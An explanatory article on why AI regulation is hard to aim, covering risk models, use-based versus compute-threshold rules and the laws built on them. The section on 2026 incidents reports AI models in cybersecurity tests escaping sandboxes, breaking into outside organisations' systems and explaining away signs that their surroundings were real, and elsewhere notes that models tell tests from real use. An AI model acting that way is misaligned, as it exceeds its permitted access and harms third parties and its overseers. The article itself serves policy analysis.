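# Why AI regulation is hard to aim when the sources of risk are uncertain and overlap with capability research

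## What it means for an AI rule to hit its target

AI regulation is the set of binding rules governments use to try to limit the harm that artificial intelligence does or might do. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that state lawmakers in the United States introduced over 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them, on subjects as varied as deepfakes, biased decision-making software and rogue AI systems. A smaller group of rules, some in force and many only proposed, concerns the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks for a user. Supporters of the rules worry about very large-scale harm, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down.

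Rules of this kind are hard to aim because experts disagree about how advanced AI would cause a disaster, and therefore about which activities a rule should cover. Much of the work that could make a model dangerous also makes it more useful or easier to study, so a rule that slows the dangerous work tends to delay those benefits too.

### Accuracy, precision and spillover

The *accuracy* of a rule is how far it bears on the activities that actually produce the risk. Its *precision* is how little it bears on anything else. *Spillover* is the burden that the rule places on harmless or beneficial activity, so an imprecise rule has a lot of it. Lawyers have older names for the same faults. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a legal definition under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that it should have covered, and over-inclusive if it takes in cases that need no regulation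 given the rule's purpose. (Schuett uses "precision" for something else, namely whether people can tell clearly if a definition applies to them.)

A rule can be narrow and still miss the danger, or cover the danger along with much that is harmless. Suppose the danger lies in a handful of very large training projects. A law requiring warning labels on children's chatbots is narrow but does not address that danger. A law requiring a licence for any program that learns from data would cover all the dangerous projects, but also spam filters and weather-forecasting programs. A single definition can be both too broad and too narrow. Schuett points out that if a statute defines AI as a system able to achieve goals in the world, it includes game-playing programs that need no regulation and excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its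 goals.

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Of 100 AI projects, 5 are dangerous. A rule for projects above a certain size covers 20 projects, 4 of them dangerous. After complaints from industry, legislators raise the threshold, and the rule then covers only 8 projects, 3 of them dangerous. If the rule applied to every project, it would cover all 5 dangerous ones and 95 that are not.

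| Rule | Projects it covers | Dangerous ones among them | Accuracy | Precision | Harmless projects it burdens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First threshold | 20 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 20% | 16 |
| Stricter threshold | 8 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 37.5% | 5 |
| No threshold | 100 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 5% | 95 |

The stricter threshold spares 11 harmless projects but misses one additional dangerous project. Whether that is better depends on what the projects are. Almost nobody would accept the tradeoff if the dangerous project could cause a pandemic, but almost everybody would if it could produce some additional spam and the 11 others included cancer research. Both thresholds beat chance. A rule that picked 20 of the 100 projects at random would catch one dangerous project on average.

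Real legislators do not know that there are 5 dangerous projects, let alone which ones, so they cannot calculate either percentage. The percentages also measure projects rather than harm. If one of the five projects carries most of the danger, a rule with an accuracy of 80% may still miss nearly all of it. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, a 2023 law review article, Kaminski warns that risk regulation works best on problems that are easy to quantify, and that it can make policy decisions look technical. For example, whoever sets a threshold decides how many harmless projects it is worth burdening to catch one more dangerous one, even though the threshold looks like an engineering parameter.

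### Why lawmakers use proxies

The rule in the illustration used size as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger itself. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains the appeal of proxies with an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. Some people drive safely at 60 miles per hour and others drive dangerously at 50, yet "Speed Limit 55" is far easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely". The article acknowledges that lawmakers can do without a proxy, as in the Sherman Act, the foundation of American antitrust law, which simply declares contracts in restraint of trade illegal. The drawback is that judges and officials then have to decide, case by case, what the words cover.

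For AI models, the usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. Any proxy adds errors on top of any mistakes lawmakers make about the danger. A rule based on size, for example, will miss small projects that are dangerous and cover huge ones that are harmless.

Many technology laws have missed their targets. In 2011 Nevada passed a law on driverless cars that defined them so loosely that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. Companies also design around a proxy once they know where the limit is. When the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling them there until the department tightened the rules a year later. Even a proxy that nobody tries to evade can become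 outdated. In 1991, American export controls defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers overtook that figure, and by the end of 2000 the government had raised it to 85,000 million. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the threshold no longer measured anything that mattered. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that controls of this type nevertheless stayed in force until 2006.

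### Four accounts of the danger

Choosing a proxy requires a *risk model*, an account of how AI would cause serious harm, through whom and at what stage. Four risk models dominate the debate.

*Misuse* is harm done by people who deliberately use an AI system for attacks, fraud or weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, describes AI-assisted scams and cyberattacks as already happening. It also notes that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

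*Loss of control* is harm done by AI systems that nobody can stop and that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It can happen without anyone intending harm, and it could begin before the public has access to the system. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a developer could test a model and miss a dangerous ability.

*Concentration of power* means that a company, a government or a small group gains so much power from controlling advanced AI that nobody else can restrain it. An authoritarian state might use AI to watch and suppress its population. In democracies, people more often worry that a few AI developers will gain enough political influence to weaken the oversight meant to constrain them. Curl and Rozenshtein trace this concern to older arguments about monopoly.

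*Economic disruption* is the harm that follows if AI takes over paid work faster than people and institutions can adapt. Unlike the other harms, it can occur even when everyone involved uses the technology lawfully and as its makers intended. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, while others expect a significant fall in employment and wages.

Many people believe in several of these at once. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay in January 2026 that listed autonomous AI, misuse by individuals, misuse by states and economic disruption among the main dangers. Quartz observed that the essay also marketed Anthropic as the company that worries. The evidence is stronger for some of these dangers than for others. Later in 2026, after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much harm a leading model could do in cybersecurity, Amodei wrote that biological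 risks might come soon and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates evidence and severity separately for each risk, and describes the effects on jobs, education and social life as limited so far but cumulative. A government that regulates only where the evidence is strongest is therefore choosing a risk model, even if it doesn't mean to.

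Whom a rule should target depends on the risk model. For misuse, the targets are customers and criminals; for loss of control, the developer's own laboratory; for concentration of power, whoever owns the best systems; and for economic disruption, ordinary employers. If the risk model changes, a different five of the 100 projects count as dangerous, so the accuracy of every rule changes even if its wording stays the same.

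### How companies make a model, and where a rule can apply

A modern AI model is a large network of simple processing units, and its abilities depend on the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. Training sets these weights automatically. Developers first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other data. They then run the data through the model in a process called *pretraining*, which adjusts the weights until the model captures the patterns in the data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining is large and expensive enough for regulators to measure, and rules based on training compute apply at this stage.

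Further training then turns the pretrained model into something people can use. An important method is *reinforcement learning*, in which developers reward the model for good results. Sometimes people judge the output; in mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer. This stage matters more for regulation than it once did. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements have increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, including letting a model use more computing on each answer. A rule that covers only pretraining will miss those gains. Developers also connect the model to other software, such as filters that block harmful requests and tools that let it browse the web or run programs.

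*Release* makes the system available to outsiders. A company may run it on its own computers and sell access, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. Release is a natural point to require tests or impose conditions, and it resembles the moment when a car or a drug goes on the market.

A company can use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The model is then doing real tasks, often with fewer restrictions than customers would face. Companies may use versions that comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or start training runs. Outsiders learn little about this use because there are no customers to complain and no independent researchers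 to run tests. One federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would allow enforcement only against systems that a company releases externally. That may be enough to address misuse by the public, but it could come much too late to prevent loss of control, especially if the most advanced future systems are used first inside the companies that build them, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts.

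### Whom to regulate

Lawmakers also have to choose who must follow a rule. Curl and Rozenshtein identify seven kinds of actor between the chip and the eventual harm: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, companies that build applications on the models, platforms such as online marketplaces and social networks, and end users. They sort actors by role because one company, such as Google, can fill several.

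The further upstream a rule applies, the more it tends to give up precision to gain reach. A chipmaker cannot tell what its chips will compute, so export controls constrain medical research and climate modelling just as much as weapons development. But upstream rules are much more practical to enforce because there are few firms to watch. A single company supplies all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading chip factories use. Downstream, a hospital or a bank knows exactly what it is using AI for, so a rule can forbid one use and leave the others alone. Downstream rules are harder to enforce, because the people who most need stopping may be anonymous or abroad, and the rules lose accuracy whenever those people ignore them.

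Even the precision of downstream rules is disputable. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on uses can burden model developers as much as rules on models do, because customers facing compliance costs may decide not to adopt AI at all.

A related choice is whether to restrict what attackers can do or to strengthen their potential victims. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that limits on offensive capabilities may also degrade beneficial ones, because the two are often the same. A model that can discuss virology in detail might help one person build a weapon or another develop a vaccine. They therefore recommend strengthening defences where possible, for instance by using AI to find and repair security holes before criminals find them. They concede that this does not always work, because there is no real defence against nuclear weapons and governments have had to restrict the weapons themselves.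 Disagreements about AI regulation are partly about how far AI resembles computer security in this respect, and how far it resembles nuclear weapons.

### Three difficulties

Spillover is a significant problem because dangerous work overlaps with other work. Researchers who want to learn how to control powerful models need powerful models to experiment on, and they use the same chips and many of the same training methods as colleagues doing *capability research*, which is work to make AI systems able to do more. A law that restricts capability research needs a definition that distinguishes the two groups.

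A rule's dependence on the risk model is harder to see, because the rule can look sensible until one asks which danger it is for. A deliberate slowdown in AI progress would give society time to prepare for some harms, but the blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, warns that it could increase misuse, since thieves would have longer to steal a model's weights and dangerous abilities would have longer to spread beyond the leading companies. The same essay recommends a hard cap on computing for dangers that might arrive suddenly and a progressive tax for those that grow smoothly with capability. Someone who is wrong about the risk could therefore pick the wrong instrument, even if they do everything else right.

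The third difficulty is *retargeting*, or changing what a rule covers after new information about the risk arrives. AI changes faster than legislatures act. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht describes how the drafters of the European Union's AI Act repeatedly focused on the current technical approach, and the field then moved on. Leicht also doubts that SB 1047, a California bill with compute thresholds, would have been able to classify the leading models a year later. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between regulating early and waiting for the technology to settle an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while holding out for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm in the meantime.

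## Regulate harmful uses and leave research alone

Governments could avoid the aiming problem by regulating what people do with AI and leaving its development alone. They have usually treated technology this way. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) points out that no single law regulates how companies build computers, though anyone who commits a crime with a computer is liable for it. The essay appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI and would gain from such a policy.

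The argument also appeals to people who worry about the power of large companies. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who says that the maker of a model, like the maker of a word processor, can't ensure that nobody will use the product to do harm. He expects that if the law holds toolmakers liable anyway, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will make general-purpose tools. He wants regulation to cover applications instead, in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

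### Why the danger depends on context

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for this position. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and they think people will remain in control of it. They argue that most of the danger comes from how people and organisations use AI, and that a model usually lacks the context to tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

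Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick employees into giving away their passwords. The attacker searches social media for people who have posted personal details, has a model write each of them a convincing message, and uses the passwords they send back. Reading public profiles and writing persuasive emails are ordinary office work. They become an attack only when someone combines them, which happens in the attacker's own software, outside the model. A model that writes such emails for marketers can also write them for phishers, and training it to refuse would take a useful tool away from the marketers. Giving the model more information about its users, such as personal data, might help it judge their intentions but would create a new target for thieves.

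*Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the same point about the US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews. The FTC does not pursue the makers of models that can write such reviews. A model has no obvious way to tell a real customer who wants help with a review from a spammer.

Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where attacks arrive. Email filters and browser warnings stop phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message. For biological weapons, they would screen purchases of the materials. They call this approach *resilience*, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. It has very little effect on AI research, because screening orders for synthetic DNA does not slow that research down.

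In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with attempts to limit who has powerful models. Nuclear controls were enormously expensive, but they could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that public models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. If restrictions delay access by only months, they argue, the urgent task is to prepare for everyone having the capability. They cite automated tools for finding security holes, which have outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders made them a standard part of their work.

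Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful. When computer worms were new, attackers had a large advantage, and teenagers brought down major shopping sites. Schools, hospitals and power grids are still badly defended. Governments have neglected resilience, they explain, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. This is a significant weakness in a strategy meant to be practical, because its success depends on governments doing many things well that, by their own account, the American government has so far done poorly.

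### Laws that already name the harm

Much of the law that a use-based approach needs is already in force. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. Congress passed it before algorithms were common in medicine, yet it applies to an AI tool that handles patient data. Because it protects the data whatever technology is used, a law like this needs little adjustment when the technology changes.

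Tests before release have the opposite problem, because they can come too early. A commentary in Fortune (2026) raises the question of how a regulator could certify a system's behaviour with a tool that did not exist when the system was tested. It proposes continuous evaluation in real use, modelled on the rules for driving or practising medicine.

Even so, a sector can be too broad a category for judging risk. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it may be a "category error" to label all of insurance or hiring as high-risk. One insurer may use AI to refuse claims and another to turn scanned forms into text, and these two tasks differ more in risk than insurance and hiring do on average. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends looking at the whole chain of events that leads to harm in a particular use. That is more accurate than a list of sectors, but it requires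 much more work from the regulator.

### Research with unforeseeable results

The case for leaving research alone rests largely on how little anyone knows about what could go wrong. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell 2024), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, distinguishes risk from uncertainty. When regulators face a risk, such as brake failure in cars, they know what might happen and can estimate how often. Under uncertainty, nobody can list the possible outcomes or estimate their odds.

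Howell thinks risk management suits older software, which engineers designed to behave in precisely specified ways. Generative models produce endlessly varied output, and people use them in businesses and societies that are themselves poorly understood. Developers cannot plan to prevent harms that nobody has imagined. Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and recommends rules for specific uses, insurance, and compensation for victims.

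Benefits are uncertain as well as risks. In the AEI interview *Regulating AI*, Howell calls uncertainty "a two-sided thing". A rule that prevents an experiment also prevents any useful discovery it would have produced, and no cost-benefit analysis can include that loss because nobody knows what the discovery would have been.

These arguments support light regulation of research better than they support rules on use. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object that legislators who regulate uses must identify the major risks of each use in advance, which Howell says they cannot do. Insurance has a similar problem. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, insurers can price car cover because they have records of past accidents, and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. Insurance and compensation make sense for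 harms that are frequent and survivable, since those soon produce a record, but they would do little about an engineered pandemic.

### Publishing a model as free speech

In the United States, opponents of rules on research also have a constitutional argument. A law requiring developers to get a licence before publishing a model's weights would restrict publication in advance, and courts are deeply suspicious of such restrictions under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

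The main precedent is encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the federal government once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Congress also shifted a bill on bomb-making instructions from restricting publication to restricting use. Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft, in 1995, would have made it a crime to distribute the instructions on the internet at all, but the version that became law applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime.

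Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. Programmers can read source code and learn from it, but weights are billions of numbers that a computer produced. Although researchers study them, most people who download weights want to run the model. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the government may regulate what code does even if the code is also speech. The free-speech argument also protects only publication, so it doesn't cover a company's use of a secret model in its own laboratory, where people worry most about loss of control.

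### Use-based rules can cost more

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, had already disputed supporters' frequent claim that rules on use are the lighter option. His Hyperdimensional newsletter *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* warned that regulating "use" or "risk" often results in a far broader scope. The Carnegie paper supports this with the examples of the European Union's AI Act and a group of similar American state bills. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses.

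Ball and Ramakrishnan look most closely at HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. Legislators in at least a dozen states proposed the same basic framework. The Texas bill dealt with discrimination by AI systems in areas such as banking, insurance, healthcare, education and employment. It would have required developers, distributors and business users other than small businesses to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services or jobs in these areas.

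The bill defined "decision" so broadly that it covered minor choices on the way to a final one. Suppose a company advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, so the company might need an impact assessment for posting it. It might need another if a chatbot helped to write the job description. A court could have read the bill more sensibly, but employers would have had to rely on it to do so. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect such paperwork to move decisions about AI up to senior management, although new technologies usually spread best if ordinary employees can experiment with them.

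A rule on uses can have much more spillover than a rule on models. Ball and Ramakrishnan count between five and ten American companies at the frontier of AI development, while a law like HB 1709 would reach a large share of the economy.

This is a strong objection to use-based rules that require paperwork before anyone has done anything wrong. It has little force against the ban on fake reviews, which places no burden on honest businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of it, since their complaint about high-risk sectors is nearly the same. Supporters of use-based rules can meet the objection by prohibiting specific harmful acts, but they then give up much of their ability to prevent harm.

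### Harm before anyone uses the product

Better drafting does not help if the harm comes before there is a product. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that deceptive or hostile tendencies would arise during training, and that users would be largely unable to detect them. They added that a rule on users makes no sense when an AI system might defraud or blackmail those same users. This was mostly a prediction at the time, but in 2026 several leading developers disclosed that models under test had entered the computer systems of outside organisations.

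In the best-known case, OpenAI disclosed in July that models in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped from their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some safety filters to measure what the models could do. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe it as the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public. OpenAI learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, according to *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer.

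Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models were told in the test instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything.

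At first, Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, it revised that judgment and disclosed a fourth incident, from January. It found that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In a simulated version of one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no sign that any model had pursued a goal other than its assigned task.

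Meta and Google had similar incidents. Meta said a testing partner's error had given its model unintended internet access (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed in September that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test by an outside security firm. The models reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

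The known damage was small, and the incidents don't resemble an AI takeover, but they do weaken one step in the argument of *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system that takes commands too literally to fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusts it with important ones, and they expect its developer to shut it down and redesign it. In 2026 the harm came from the minor tasks themselves. Developers did respond, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, but its earliest known incident was by then about six months old.

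The Hugging Face case also provides some evidence for resilience. The company detected and contained the intrusion itself. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked their requests. The staff used a freely downloadable model instead. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this problem of missing context, and here it delayed a victim during an emergency.

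### How far existing law reaches

Breaking into computers is already illegal, as defenders of use-based rules can point out, but computer-crime laws generally require a person with a guilty mind. HSF Kramer explains that under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, the offender must intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. Another section covers "causing an act to be done", which might include setting an AI agent to work. A prosecutor would still need to show that someone at the developer knew about the unauthorised act, and in these tests apparently nobody did.

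Civil liability fits better. Courts are used to asking whether a defendant owed the victim a duty of care, whether its precautions were adequate and whether their failure caused the loss, and they can ask the same of a developer. Employers are also liable for many wrongs that their employees commit at work, even without knowing of them, but HSF Kramer notes that no court has decided whether the same applies to AI agents. Ordinary negligence law may well be enough for losses like those of 2026. But it works only if the victim notices the intrusion and can trace it, and Hugging Face could not say who was behind its attack until OpenAI came forward five days later. A lawsuit also cannot fully compensate for harm that exceeds everything the developer owns.

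Duties to report incidents could close part of this gap, but lawmakers have written them mainly for finished products or large disasters. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena find that three of the four types require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and they doubt that the Hugging Face case meets this standard. In Europe, the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test. HSF Kramer had thought that the Act's reporting duties might apply to the incident, but *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*,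 by the Centre for European Policy (cep), concludes that they probably do not.

The EU exemption is meant to leave research alone, as the use-based view recommends. It now covers the only stage at which these models are known to have broken into other people's systems without being told to.

A defender could answer by proposing a security duty that requires anyone who tests a model for dangerous abilities to isolate and monitor the test. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Such a duty would cost little compared with training a model, and it would leave researchers free to study whatever they liked. But it would regulate laboratories, which defenders of the use-based view wanted to avoid. Regulators would also have to specify which models are capable enough to need containment, and they could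 not base that decision on how the models are used, because nobody has put them to use yet.

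## Regulate models trained above a set amount of computing

Lawmakers who want to regulate a model before anyone uses it usually base the rules on how much computing is used to train it. A developer reserves chips and plans a training run months ahead, so it can tell a regulator roughly how much computing the run will use before there is a model to test.

A high threshold also excludes small developers. University laboratories and ordinary startups train models with thousands of times less computing than the leading companies, so they don't need an exemption and can tell without a lawyer that the law doesn't apply to them.

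For several years, compute was also a fairly good guide to what a model could do. In 2020 Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, showed that language models get steadily better at predicting text as developers train them with more compute. OpenAI trained GPT-3 that year with about 3 × 10²³ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly 65 times as much. GPT-3 wrote fluent but unreliable paragraphs, whereas GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam.

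### Counting the operations

One line of arithmetic gives a good estimate of a model's training compute:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. When a model predicts the next token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a total, which is two operations per weight. Calculating how to adjust the weights then takes about four more operations per weight.

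Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ operations, or 9 × 10²⁴, which is just under the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Doubling the tokens raises the total to 1.8 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those parameters count in this calculation.

The formula covers pretraining, but later stages can also push a model over a threshold. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates its own answers, at two operations per weight for each token, and then trains on them, at six more. If the model in the example generated and trained on 2 trillion tokens, it would use another 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations and exceed the European threshold without any additional pretraining. A statute therefore has to specify which stages count. California's current law counts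 the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

Regulators can check a developer's figure against its hardware. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and developers get perhaps 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand of these chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month and 10²⁶ in nine or ten months. The check is imprecise because chips work faster at lower numerical precision. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, estimates that switching to 8-bit arithmetic multiplies speed by about 2 on older chips and 4.4 on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. The law counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so a regulator who knows only the number of chips could be wrong by a factor of four.

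### The thresholds in law

President Biden introduced the first prominent American threshold in an executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No known model had used that many. The order set a far lower threshold, 10²³, for models that learn mainly from biological sequences such as DNA, where even a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

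The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which may be well before training ends. A developer may argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold. The American think tank Third Way notes that the Commission may also designate models below the threshold case by case because of what they can do.

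California's SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and to some modified versions of them. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) recalls that eight of the state's representatives in Congress took the unusual step of intervening on the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill would have imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model. Liability for AI developers was also among the bill's most controversial provisions (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

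A year later Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53. It keeps the threshold at 10²⁶ operations but applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois then passed their own laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the Illinois law as closely mirroring the other two, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the definitions in all three nearly identical.

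| Law | Status | Training compute | Revenue or spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Above 10²⁵ | None |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Above 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million |
| California SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million |
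| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Above 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties |

The resemblance is probably deliberate. Dunne (2026) thinks the three states coordinated, and OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as a de facto national standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and says a consensus is forming around the requirement that developers write and publish safety frameworks.

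Besides incident reports, all three state laws require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Illinois also requires large developers to have an annual independent audit, according to KPMG. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for more prescriptive rules. Transparency requirements also do relatively little harm if the computing threshold covers a harmless model, since its developer only has to write some unnecessary documents.

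Even a perfect trigger determines only which companies a law covers. OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, yet Pho reports that the state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which is not based on compute. Wiener told Pho's paper that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

### The argument in 2024

The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the standard case for compute thresholds in 2024. They conceded that compute is a crude measure of risk, but argued that it is inexpensive to measure, outsiders can verify it, and it is available before a model exists. They knew of no other measure with all these advantages. They wanted regulators to use it as a first filter to select the models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models would then determine which precautions each one needed.

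Sara Hooker, who then ran the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued the same year that the thresholds would probably fail. Hooker pointed to small new models that beat much larger old ones. One was Meta's Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters that outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion. The gap in compute was smaller than the gap in size because Meta trained on more text. By the formula above, with 15 trillion tokens for Llama and 3.5 trillion for Falcon, the newer model took about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fifth of the older one's 3.8 × 10²⁴. Hooker also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale, and therefore that 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations marked a meaningful boundary.

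These positions are closer than they look. Heim and Koessler relied only on a rough correlation between compute and risk, which existed in 2024, and never claimed that a model becomes dangerous at a particular number of operations. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defends compute and cost thresholds as part of a case for rules that help society identify and study the risks. A rough correlation is enough for this argument too, because a rule that mainly collects information doesn't need a precise threshold.

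However, a filter that selects a harmless model makes a much less serious error than one that misses a dangerous model, because only the selected models are examined and the mistake discovered. The case for a filter therefore depends on how often very capable models stay below the computing threshold, and that frequency has changed a great deal since 2024.

### Capable models below the line

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and uses 37 billion of its parameters on each token. By the formula, V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one.

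Reinforcement learning is part of the reason a compute threshold can miss a more capable model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, reports that developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. Around September 2024, they found techniques that let them expand the later stages effectively. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because adding compute to post-training improved the model more than adding it to pretraining. A threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, its more capable successor. Epoch AI did not expect compute to keep falling, because OpenAI could not yet expand post-training to the scale of GPT-4.5's total, and it thought GPT-6 would probably need more compute again.

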